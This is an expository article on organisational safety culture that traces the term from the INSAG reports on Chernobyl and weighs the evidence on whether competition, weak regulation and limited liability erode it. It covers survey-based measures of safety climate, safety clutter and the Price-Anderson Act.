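# Safety culture and its drivers: regulation, competitive pressure and the perceived cost of safety

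## What safety culture is and what is said to erode it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with speed, output or money. The phrase comes from nuclear power and is now also used in aviation, oil, chemicals, railways and medicine, mostly to explain why one organisation has disasters and another with much the same equipment does not. Airlines are a common example. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, reports in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes some of the difference to money and most of it to culture, but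 offers no calculation that separates the two.

Many engineers and accident investigators believe that commercial pressure erodes a good safety culture, and critics of the companies that train the most capable AI models now make the same claim about those companies. The belief is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately. The accident that gave the subject its name helps to distinguish them.

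### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether, in a blackout, a turbine that was still spinning down could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the operators let the power fall too far and could bring it back only to 200. To hold it there, they withdrew most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so restrain the chain reaction. At low power in this type of reactor, the RBMK, more steam in the core raised the power, which in turn made more steam. When the test began, the flow of cooling water dropped, steam built up, and by Soviet calculations the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.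 By that September, 31 plant workers and firefighters had died, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000 people.

Soviet experts gave their account of the Chernobyl accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in late August 1986. The agency's panel of outside specialists, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), then wrote its own account in a week. This report, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), is usually called INSAG-1. The panel followed the Soviet version closely. It placed the root cause in the "human element", saying that operators had broken rules and switched off protection systems, and that the station had treated the test as purely electrical and gone ahead without formal approval from its own safety group. The panel concluded that procedures and discipline were not enough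 and that every nuclear plant also needed a "safety culture". INSAG later claimed to have coined the term in this report, while Reason dates the idea, if not the phrase, to 1980.

INSAG-1 does not define safety culture. A second report in 1988 expanded on the idea and referred to the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work bears on a plant's safety. The agency's director general conceded that this still left the meaning open in his foreword to a third report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, where the definition now commonly quoted first appears. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as "an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". Later writers often get the date wrong (Reason's 1997 book gives 1988). Energoatom's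 *Safety culture*, a web page of Ukraine's nuclear operator, still carries a close version of the definition and cites a rule of 2024.

Most of INSAG-4 describes what "overriding priority" would look like on an ordinary working day. The operating company publishes a policy that puts safety ahead of production and project schedules when they conflict. It employs enough experienced people that nobody has to rush safety work. Managers do not base bonuses on output alone or punish mistakes so harshly that staff hide them. When safety work delays a reactor's restart, they tell staff that the delay was right. The panel expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it added pages of questions for companies to ask themselves. In later guidance, the IAEA still warned that even a comprehensive check of equipment and documents might not reveal how strong a plant's safety culture is. Whether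 staff surveys can do better is disputed.

INSAG revised its view of Chernobyl in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, after two Soviet commissions reopened the case. The control rods had a design fault. When operators inserted fully withdrawn rods to shut the reactor down, the rods could at first raise the power in the lower part of the core, and the panel now thought it likely that this had triggered the accident. The fault had been discovered in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants that it would restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but it never did. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused that accident. Some of the violations attributed to them were not violations. In 1986 the Soviet experts had described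 a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such ban existed.

INSAG still faulted the operators. They had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and the panel called this the most reprehensible of their actions. But it now found safety culture at least as deficient among designers, manufacturers and regulators. It listed a regulatory regime "unable to counter pressures for production" among the broader causes.

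Others close to the events explained the Chernobyl accident differently. Valery Legasov, one of the Soviet investigators, blamed the scientific managers and the designers. He also called the accident "the inevitable apotheosis of the economic system", in a passage reprinted by Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 repeated a technical error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

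The panel gave almost the same diagnosis of poor safety culture in both reports, even though the facts had changed greatly. In 1986 it described operators who broke rules, and in 1992 it described designers who ignored a known fault. The panel may have identified an underlying problem the first time, or the concept may be loose enough to fit whatever an inquiry finds. In both reports, the panel reasoned backwards from the explosion to the culture that must have preceded it.

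### The terms

INSAG defines safety culture as an ideal that a plant either has or lacks. Other bodies use the phrase neutrally. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, tells pilots in *Safety culture* (2021) that every organisation has a safety culture and that some are better than others; informally, culture is "the way we do things around here". The neutral sense is more useful for asking whether something erodes a safety culture, because it allows for degrees.

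| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | The shared habits, beliefs and priorities that decide how much weight an organisation gives to danger when it conflicts with other goals | An operator halts a test over an odd reading, and colleagues think nothing of it |
| Safety climate | What employees say in surveys about the priority of safety at a given time | In this spring's questionnaire, 60% of a plant's workers agree that their supervisor puts safety before output |
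| Process safety | The prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions | A refinery tests the valve that keeps a tank from bursting |
| Personal safety | The prevention of everyday injuries | The same refinery puts handrails on its stairs |
| Production pressure | Pressure to meet schedules, output or budgets, whether or not there is a rival | A grid dispatcher makes Chernobyl postpone its test and go on supplying electricity |
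| Competitive pressure | Production pressure that comes from the prospect of losing customers, investors or a lead to a rival | An airline inspects its aircraft less often because a cheaper carrier is taking its passengers |

The dispatcher's delay kept the reactor at half power for hours. INSAG-7 attributes the operators' failure to reach the planned test power to those hours and the steep power reduction that followed. No other power company was competing for Chernobyl's customers, so this production pressure did not come from competition.

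The distinction between process safety and personal safety resembles Reason's distinction between organisational and individual accidents. In an individual accident, one person or a small group is often both the cause and the victim, and little protects them from the hazard. An organisational accident happens in a system with many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and trained operators, and occurs only when gaps in all the layers line up. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) applies the same concept of safety culture to both. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, argues that culture matters more for organisational accidents, for two reasons. People in a control room sit far from the hazard and easily stop fearing it, unlike a miner who can see the roof that might fall on him. The layers of defence are also spread across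 the organisation, so only something as widespread as culture can weaken them all and leave the gaps unrepaired.

Reason's description of a perfect safety culture is nearly as well known as INSAG's definition. He saw it as an engine that keeps driving the organisation towards the greatest possible resistance to its hazards, "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". Commercial concerns are the first obstacle to this ideal, which he thought hard to achieve in the real world but still worth striving for.

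### The argument from money and competition

Put as premises, the common argument runs like this:

1. Safety work costs money now, and its benefit is an accident that does not happen, which nobody sees.
2. Rivals who spend less on safety therefore gain customers, investors or time.
3. Small economies that do no visible harm become the normal way of working.
4. Outside rules and inspectors do not make up the difference.

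The conclusion that safety culture decays until there is an accident depends on assuming, without support, that no other force is strong enough to stop the decay. Lawsuits, insurance premiums, professional pride and the fear of dying might all be strong enough.

The psychology behind the first premise is well described. Reason borrows the organisation theorist Karl Weick's idea that safety is a "dynamic non-event", meaning that people have to keep working to produce it, but the result is an ordinary day that draws no attention. It would support the premise if managers cut inspections and training after quiet years, knowing exactly what the work cost but having no figure for what it prevented. Savings that arrived soon enough to show up in the same manager's budget would count against it. The IAEA claims some such savings in its 1998 advice, for example from better planning of maintenance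 shutdowns, but gives no figures. If these savings exist and managers overlook them, the premise holds for the perceived cost of safety (what decision-makers believe the work costs them, net of the benefit they believe it brings) but not for the cost shown in the accounts, and the firm needs better information more than it needs an inspector.

Finding out whether firms gain an advantage over rivals by skimping on safety requires evidence from many firms, not single disasters. The argument would be stronger if accident rates rose when competition sharpened or profits fell, or if careless firms took business from careful ones. Evidence that passengers, lenders and insurers deserted a company after a crash would weaken it, as would figures showing no connection. The 42-fold spread between airlines is consistent with either view. The most dangerous carriers were still in business in 1995, which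 suggests that the market was slow to punish them, but the safest were still in business too. Chernobyl fits the first, third and fourth premises quite well even though the plant had no competitors, which makes it an awkward case for the argument. If state monopolies under a production plan do as badly as private firms in a market, competition adds little to the production pressure that exists anyway, and the second premise could be removed without much loss.

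Accident inquiries support the third premise, about small economies, more than any other. Safety researchers call the process drift. The anthropologist Constance Perin used the phrase "the unrocked boat" for the years before the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London, when there were no serious incidents and safeguards slowly wore away. Reason borrows the phrase and finds the same pattern at Barings, the British bank. Its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings were unaccounted for, but they put the matter off because there was "always something else more pressing", and the bank collapsed soon afterwards. The neglected warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina look much the same.

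However, all of this evidence shares a weakness. Investigators start from a disaster and search backwards for ignored warnings, and hardly anyone investigates the ignored warnings after which nothing happened. Records made before the outcome was known, from organisations that later had accidents and similar ones that did not, would be much better evidence.

An organisation that grew stricter during years without a disaster would be evidence against drift. British Airways may be one. According to Reason, the number of safety reports filed by its flight crews more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, under a promise that the company would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported. Between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds. The airline ran the reporting system itself, and two years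 is a short time, but it was at least looking harder for problems while facing competition and with no recent disaster to prompt it.

Outside regulation failed badly in the Soviet case. A commission whose findings the IAEA published with INSAG-7 noted that the country's nuclear safety inspectorate, the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety, belonged until 1984 to the ministry in charge of the RBMK's design. The committee approved a safety report for Chernobyl that listed no departures from the safety regulations, although the design departed from them in ways that contributed to the accident. This shows what happens when the regulator and the designer answer to the same minister, but it is much weaker evidence about private companies that face an independent inspectorate. For those companies, evidence that regulators lack the staff, expertise or independence to challenge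 them would support the fourth premise. The premise would be weakened if accidents fell after a country tightened its regime but did not fall in similar countries that left theirs alone. Compliance records would not settle the matter, because an organisation could pass every inspection while still in the lowest of the three stages of safety culture that the IAEA set out in 1998, where it treats safety as something the authorities demand and sees no use in it for itself.

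The conclusion sets no date, so anyone can say that a company without accidents has simply not had its accident yet. To be testable, the claim has to be that safety culture gets measurably worse under these pressures, and faster than in comparable organisations that are not under them. Hudson (2003), in *Applying the lessons of high risk industries to health care*, believed that the opposite had happened in commercial aviation and the oil and gas industry. Both are fiercely competitive, yet he considered their safety exemplary and credited positive attitudes and formal safety management. Two years later, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, which makes oil and gas a weaker example than aviation.

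Safety cultures can also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to money. Reason describes the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s, when steam was replacing sail and Britain was at peace with the other major powers. Officers had to find work for sailors who no longer had sails to mend, and promotion went to captains whose ships shone. Captains often bought the polish themselves, and crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water.

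## Whether safety culture can be measured and predicts accidents

Testing whether competition or weak rules erode safety culture requires a measure taken before any accident. The usual one is a questionnaire on safety climate, a term the psychologist Dov Zohar introduced in 1980. Employees rate how much they agree with statements about their workplace, and researchers average the answers for each crew, site or company. They treat the average as a snapshot of the more durable habits and beliefs that make up the culture, though many use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably.

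### Questionnaires, interviews and maturity scales

Researchers do not agree on what belongs in a safety climate questionnaire. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) examined 29 of them in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, ranging from three statements to 69. Some included statements about how dangerous the job is, which is a poor guide to the employer because a roofer with an excellent employer still works at a height. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes a fairly typical survey of 39 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. One contractor gave it to staff in 2017 and again in 2020, then checked whether the scores had changed in line with its other performance figures.

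Assessors also interview staff, or watch them work and count how often they follow safe practice. Both methods can catch things that a questionnaire misses, but they are slow, and their results are hard to compare between sites. Assessors can also rate the whole organisation on a maturity scale, such as the IAEA's three stages or the longer one that Hudson uses, which runs from "pathological" to "generative". These ratings depend mostly on the assessor's judgement.

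Staff who know that their employer's licence may depend on their answers have a reason to rate its safety culture favourably. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, for example, Rolfsen describes how Norway's rail safety regulator authorised the national track operator for three years in 2009, on condition that it improved its safety management, including its culture. The operator then hired an outside firm, Det Norske Veritas, to assess the culture and repeat the assessment a year and a half later.

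### Climate scores and injuries

Many researchers have compared climate scores with injury records, and others have pooled the results in meta-analyses. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from factories, hospitals, the military and other workplaces. Across 421 groups of workers, those with better climate scores tended to have fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39 after a correction for unreliable measurement, which means that about 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries went with the climate score. As a rough guide, if scores and accidents both followed a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 groups with an above-average climate would have fewer accidents than average, compared with 50 by chance.

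For individuals, the correlation was only −0.14 across 27,639 people, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Whether one person is injured depends largely on luck, and some of that luck averages out over a group. Beus and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why correlations differ between individuals and groups, but they give more weight to the explanation that members of a group share a view of safety and therefore behave alike.

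Christian and colleagues found a group correlation between safety climate and injuries of −0.42 when injury counts came from medical or official records, and −0.21 when workers reported their own injuries. This suggests that workers who dislike their employer did not create the relationship by both rating the climate lower and remembering more injuries.

They also found that groups reporting more work pressure, including pressure to take shortcuts, had more accidents (a correlation of 0.33), although this result comes from only three samples and 103 groups. Workers' knowledge of how to do the job safely had no statistically significant relationship with accidents, even though it was strongly related to whether they behaved safely. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, had already warned that the path from climate to behaviour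 to accidents was less clear-cut than researchers commonly assumed.

None of this shows whether the poor climate or the injuries came first. A poor climate could lead to injuries, but workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may also think worse of their employer. Beus and colleagues noticed that many researchers had measured climate after the injuries it was supposed to explain, so they separated the two kinds of study. Group climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, and injuries predicted later climate with a correlation of −0.29. They call the difference very small, and with 11 samples for one correlation and 10 for the other, it could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found that climate predicted injuries more strongly than injuries predicted climate, though she mixed individuals with groups. Influence probably runs both ways,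 and a correlation from a survey taken after the injuries should not count as a prediction.

How well the score predicts later injuries also varies widely. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a given setting could lie between −0.65 and +0.18, so in some workplaces the score may not predict injuries at all. The correlation also weakened as researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the only component that predicted later injuries fairly consistently, with a correlation of −0.30.

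Injury counts can also be too low. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit which suggested that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A company that makes its workers afraid to report injuries will have a poor safety culture but a low recorded injury rate, which makes the relationship between culture and injuries look weaker in the data than it is.

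### The survey of American nuclear plants

Injury counts mostly measure personal safety. Major accidents are too rare for useful correlations, so researchers studying process safety have to use less serious warning signs. According to an early review hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), evidence of a link between culture and safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) sought to provide that evidence for nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*.

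In the summer of 2010 the researchers surveyed 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The final questionnaire had 60 statements in nine groups, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 performance measures for 2010 and for 2011. These included unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspectors' findings, chemical impurities in the plant's systems, and "allegations", the safety complaints that people make directly to the NRC. The table shows five of the nine groups.

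| Group of statements | Sample statement | Average score | Correlation with complaints to the NRC in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | "people are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues" | 5.07 | −0.38 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | "When I make a mistake, I am not afraid to report it" | 5.81 | −0.38 |
| Questioning attitude | "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety" | 5.93 | −0.48 |
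| Prioritising safety | "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" | 5.98 | −0.21 |
| Personal responsibility | "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" | 6.54 | −0.08 |

Sites with higher overall scores had fewer unplanned shutdowns, both in the year of the survey (correlation of −0.37) and in the year after (−0.27). They also had cleaner chemistry, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.45. Of the 22 comparisons for the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The comparisons overlap, so 13 somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

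The rate of industrial accidents to staff was the only measure with no significant relationship to the overall score in either year. If that holds elsewhere, a plant's injury rate is a poor stand-in for its process safety, and the meta-analyses of injuries are weaker evidence about disasters than their size suggests.

These results call for caution, partly because two of the three authors worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own safety body, which owned the survey data. Several of the performance measures also count findings that inspectors had traced to broad weaknesses such as poor decision-making, so for those measures the researchers were partly comparing the staff's opinion of the culture with the inspectors'. Shutdowns and water chemistry are better tests because they depend less on opinion. Morrow and colleagues also entered all nine groups of statements into one statistical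 model and reported that together they accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. With nine predictors and 63 sites, some of that is bound to be overfitting, and most of the models for 2011 were not significant.

They surveyed only once, so they could not tell whether a better culture had caused the better performance. They also stress that nobody has established what score counts as healthy. A regulator with few inspectors could reasonably send them to the lowest-scoring sites first, but a high score would not be a good reason to skip inspecting a plant.

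### Snorre A

In 2004 the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well beneath Snorre A, a floating platform in the North Sea, while the crew were preparing an old well slot for reuse. Gas escaped from the seabed and engulfed the platform. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's ingenuity with preventing a disaster. They argue that the blowout happened because Statoil had drawn safety-critical work into a culture of optimising business performance.

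The platform's workforce had completed a safety culture survey the year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout, to see how well the survey had predicted the investigators' findings. By the usual account, it failed to predict them, since the survey indicated a good safety culture and the investigators described a poor one.

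One survey that missed serious problems does not overturn the statistics, because correlations of −0.2 to −0.4 are weak enough for many sites to have both good scores and serious problems. Workers judge their platform by what they are used to, so if shortcuts have been normal for years, a crew can sincerely report that safety comes first. Surveys would then be least reliable where practice had slipped furthest. The survey may also have missed the problems because they lay in how the company planned and scheduled the work, which few people on the platform were in a position to judge.

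The investigators could also have been wrong, because they knew about the blowout when they judged the culture. To settle which assessment was more accurate, two teams would have had to assess the same platform at the same time, without knowing of any accident. The Baker Panel's survey at BP's refineries has a similar limitation, because it came after the Texas City explosion.

### Whether "poor culture" explains anything

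Blaming an accident on a bad safety culture explains nothing if the accident is the only evidence that the culture was bad. The two INSAG reports on Chernobyl came close to this circular reasoning, because the second kept the first's diagnosis even though the facts supporting it had changed. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, a 2015 paper on Norwegian oil regulation, describes how, after Norway put a "health, safety and environment culture" into its petroleum regulations in 2001, investigators used "poor HSE culture" to explain widespread rule-breaking. The paper warns that this explanation can lead investigators to stop looking for causes too early, and suggests that it may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing compliance.

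The MIT sociologist Susan Silbey makes a more political objection in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She found that references to safety culture had risen more than fourfold between 2000 and 2007, and she asks why the idea caught on when it did. From the nineteenth century, industrial countries had spread the cost of accidents through insurance, workers' compensation and regulation, which also gave firms a financial reason to prevent them. Advocates of freer markets spent decades attacking that system. In her view, talk of safety culture moves responsibility back onto individuals, often the workers with the least authority, and hides conflicts of interest and differences of power inside a company. She also thinks it reassures people that a dangerous and profitable technology is manageable, so they don't have to consider using less of it. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has written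 about many industrial disasters, also emphasises structure, arguing that the way a company is organised produces its culture.

Many inquiry reports can fairly be criticized as circular. That criticism doesn't apply to the nuclear survey or the forward-looking injury studies, because researchers had the scores before the outcomes occurred. These studies found a real but modest relationship between the two.

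Silbey's objection holds up better, and the survey data partly support it. At the nuclear plants, the statements about personal responsibility predicted least, because nearly everyone agreed with them. Workers' views of management predicted more, both there and in the injury studies. A company that responds to a poor score with posters and attitude training is therefore probably trying to change the wrong people. However, Silbey's argument is against a particular use of the concept. If safety culture means how much weight an organisation gives to danger, the first place to look for it is among the people who set budgets and deadlines, and power and conflicting interests become part of the explanation.

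### Signs that outsiders can check

Before an accident happens, an outsider can record some signs of the weight an organisation gives to safety that do not depend on anyone's attitude. One is how often junior staff have stopped a job when the schedule was tight, and what happened to them afterwards, since a written right to stop work means little by itself.

Another sign of safety culture is how managers treat people who report problems. The NRC includes the environment for raising concerns and the prevention of retaliation among its components of safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, cites the Millstone plant in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, where managers ignored or retaliated against workers who raised concerns, and severe safety problems followed. Both cases were picked in hindsight, but personnel files and complaint records exist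 whether or not a plant has an accident. Much of what outsiders know about AI labs comes from similar staff testimony.

More reports to the company itself, as at British Airways, are probably a good sign, but more complaints to a regulator may be a bad one. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff who complain to the NRC may have lost confidence in the plant's own procedures. In 2010 the number of these complaints per American nuclear site ranged from 1 to 66.

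Pay is the easiest of these to check because bonus schemes are written down. Christian and colleagues examined personnel practices, a category that covers hiring, training and rewards for safety. Researchers had scored these practices as present or absent, without using an attitude scale. The correlation with accidents was −0.46, the strongest of any group-level factor examined, but it is based on three samples and 129 groups and does not separate rewards from the other practices.

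## The cost of safety, perceived and real

Managers who call safety expensive may mean that it takes money, time, output or paperwork. Suppose a refinery has to test a relief valve. It pays a testing crew. If the test delays a restart, the refinery also loses time. If it has to run at half its normal rate until the result comes back, it loses output it could have sold. The staff also fill in forms about the test, some of which do nothing to keep the valve working.

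Only the crew's fee is likely to appear in a safety budget. The other costs affect project schedules, sales figures and the working day, where people notice them but rarely add them up. The mix varies by industry. At AI labs, for instance, safety mostly takes testing time and computing power.

### Safety work that adds no safety

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. An organisation can rarely show which injuries it has prevented, so it shows its audits, meetings and signed forms instead. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post by a critic of the theory, lists the theory's four kinds of safety work: social (affirming that safety matters), demonstrated (proving safety to outsiders), administrative (making and following rules)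 and physical (changing the workplace itself). *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on the first three. They had difficulty getting the organisation to make physical changes, and they often could not say what a given task was for.

Rae and Provan accept that safety work, such as filling in a form, can be useful to a firm even if it prevents no injuries. Clients and regulators want to know that a company is doing enough about safety, and without that reassurance it could not carry on its main business. The firm records this work under the same heading as work that does prevent injuries, which makes safety hard to price.

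Researchers call safety work that adds nothing "safety clutter". To classify it, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and visited 11 building sites. Some tasks have no value however well people do them. More often, a useful task becomes clutter because of how a company carries it out, for example when a briefing covers hazards the crew will not meet that day. According to earlier work by Rae and others, which the paper summarises, clutter builds up because safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and because accidents prompt companies to add tasks while hardly anything prompts them to review old ones.

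Safety clutter takes attention away from dangerous jobs, but Raheemy and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established a direct causal link to serious injuries. They also warn that a company that removes procedures too broadly may lose some that protect people.

Unnecessary paperwork makes safety look more expensive than it is. *Safety regulation* (Hale, Borys and Adams) describes a strong political consensus in several countries that workplace safety rules stifle industry and feed petty bureaucracy. Companies create some of that bureaucracy themselves. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened after governments replaced detailed rules with a general duty to run a safety management system. Companies wrote their own rules, often in far more detail than any government had asked for. An Australian trade publication,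 Water Source, reports in *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* that a water utility's construction crews became more productive when the utility removed some of this paperwork. The researchers who helped with the trial found that the documents had done little to keep anyone safe. The trial involved only one utility doing repetitive, routine work, so the result may not carry over to a chemical plant.

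### A worked example

A sensible safety measure can look like a waste of money to the person who decides on it. Suppose an accident at a plant would do $1bn of damage, and spending $4m a year on prevention would cut the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The spending is worth it because it reduces the expected damage by 0.5% of $1bn, or $5m a year.

The owner pays the whole $4m a year but shares the benefit with everyone else the accident would have harmed, including workers, neighbours and insurers. If the company is worth only $300m, the owner can lose no more than that, so the same reduction in risk is worth $1.5m a year to the owner, who would save a net $2.5m a year by cutting the programme. The owner would need to have at least $800m at stake to break even on the spending.

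The manager who makes the cut has even less reason to regret it. Over five years in the job, the chance of having no accident is 95.1% without the spending and 97.5% with it. Out of 1,000 managers who made the same cut, about 951 would leave with a clean record, each having saved $20m, and would conclude from experience that the cut had cost nothing. About half of the other 49 would have had an accident even with the spending.

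If safety spending cut a plant's annual risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, an organisation that watched 100 such plants for ten years would expect ten accidents without the spending and five with it. That is still a small sample, but far more than any one manager has. Insurers, regulators and industry bodies are therefore better placed to learn what safety work is worth, provided that companies report their accidents and near misses to them.

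The example also assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) collected the estimates for American nuclear reactors. A large official study in 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at 0.005% per reactor per year, and the NRC later raised its figure to 0.03%. Studies of particular plants ranged from 0.0002% to 0.1%, a factor of 500. Private insurers' premiums implied a 0.9% chance of an accident serious enough to trigger a large payout, about 30 times the NRC's figure for a meltdown. Dubin and Rothwell thought that either the insurance was very expensive to run or the insurers saw much more danger than the regulator did. A manager can justify very different safety budgets by choosing among these credible estimates.

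### Limited liability

Economists call an owner who cannot pay for all the harm it causes "judgment proof", because a court judgment for the full amount could not be collected. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000. An electric utility worth $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, when it would not have built the plant if it had to pay for all of them. The utility may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

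In the simplest version of his model, let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *L* the harm, and *y* the owner's assets. The best level of care for society is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral owner who must pay for any harm it causes will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, because *y* is the most it can lose. When *y* is less than *L*, the owner spends too little on care, and if *y* is small enough, it spends nothing.

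Under a negligence rule, courts make the owner pay only if it took less than reasonable care. This gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, because enough care removes the owner's liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. If a court would accept the $4m programme as reasonable care, the programme saves the owner in the example its entire expected liability of $3m a year (1% of $300m). That is still less than the programme costs, but an owner with more than $400m would now keep it.

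Insurance can strengthen or weaken an owner's incentive to take care. An insurer who covers the full $1bn and can check what the owner does will charge $5m a year less for a plant with the programme, which makes the $4m worth spending. If the insurer can't tell whether the owner is taking care, the premium is the same either way and the owner gains nothing from care. Shavell expects insurers to find it easy to check that a safety device is in place, but much harder to judge how well a utility trains its operators.

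| Situation of the owner | Yearly value to the owner of the $4m programme | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $1bn | $5m | Keeps it |
| Can lose $300m, liable for any accident | $1.5m | Cuts it |
| Can lose $300m, liable only if negligent | $3m | Cuts it |
| Has full insurance, and the insurer can check its care | $5m | Keeps it |
| Has full insurance, and the insurer cannot check its care | Nothing | Cuts it |

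An owner with $300m in assets has little reason to insure fully against a $1bn loss, since $700m of the cover would be for losses it would never have to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such rules may improve safety but can also keep out small firms whose activities are worthwhile, and that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is.

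Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the law, as well as a lack of assets, can make an owner judgment proof, either through the limited liability of companies, whose shareholders can lose no more than they put in, or through an explicit cap on liability. He adds that the effect depends largely on the type of precaution, and is greatest for those that make an accident smaller without making it less likely. A containment system that halved the damage from $1bn to $500m would be worth nothing to the owner in the example, who loses $300m in either case.

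### The Price-Anderson Act

The best-known explicit cap on liability covers American nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help a new industry get started. In the version that Dubin and Rothwell studied, each plant carried $160m of private insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country paid up to $5m per reactor, regardless of whose plant had the accident. With 100 reactors, this capped the industry's total liability to the public at $660m. Congress later raised the limit. In the magazine Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes put it at about $9.5bn, compared with credible estimates of hundreds of billions for the damage from a serious accident.

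Dubin and Rothwell studied how this arrangement affected when plant owners installed new safety systems. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required these systems at every plant, including a display to help operators read the state of the reactor in an emergency, but set no common deadline. The systems would become cheaper as other plants installed them, but owners who waited ran a slightly higher risk in the meantime. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, an owner who chose the most profitable date under the existing rules installed the systems after 3.81 years.

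Raising the shared payment from $5m to $65m per reactor brought this down only to 3.58 years. Offering a 30% discount on the $65m to owners who had installed the systems brought it down to 1.65 years. The discount works because owners pay for accidents anywhere in the industry. With 100 reactors, the NRC's estimate of the risk implies about a 3% chance of an accident somewhere each year, so the discount is worth nearly $600,000 a year to each owner. With a flat payment, an owner's precautions barely change what it can expect to pay. The model assumes its costs and probabilities, and real utilities may not have calculated this precisely, but the reasoning applies to any industry that shares its losses equally.

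Nobody knows how much the liability cap is worth to the industry. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the premiums for the insured layer to estimate what full cover would cost. They put the subsidy at $60m per reactor per year before 1982 and $22m after Congress raised the limit in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment under the same title, argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. In his 2002 article, Heyes rejected both calculations, including his own, because they depended on insurers knowing the true risk of a disaster, and he thought nobody knew it. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

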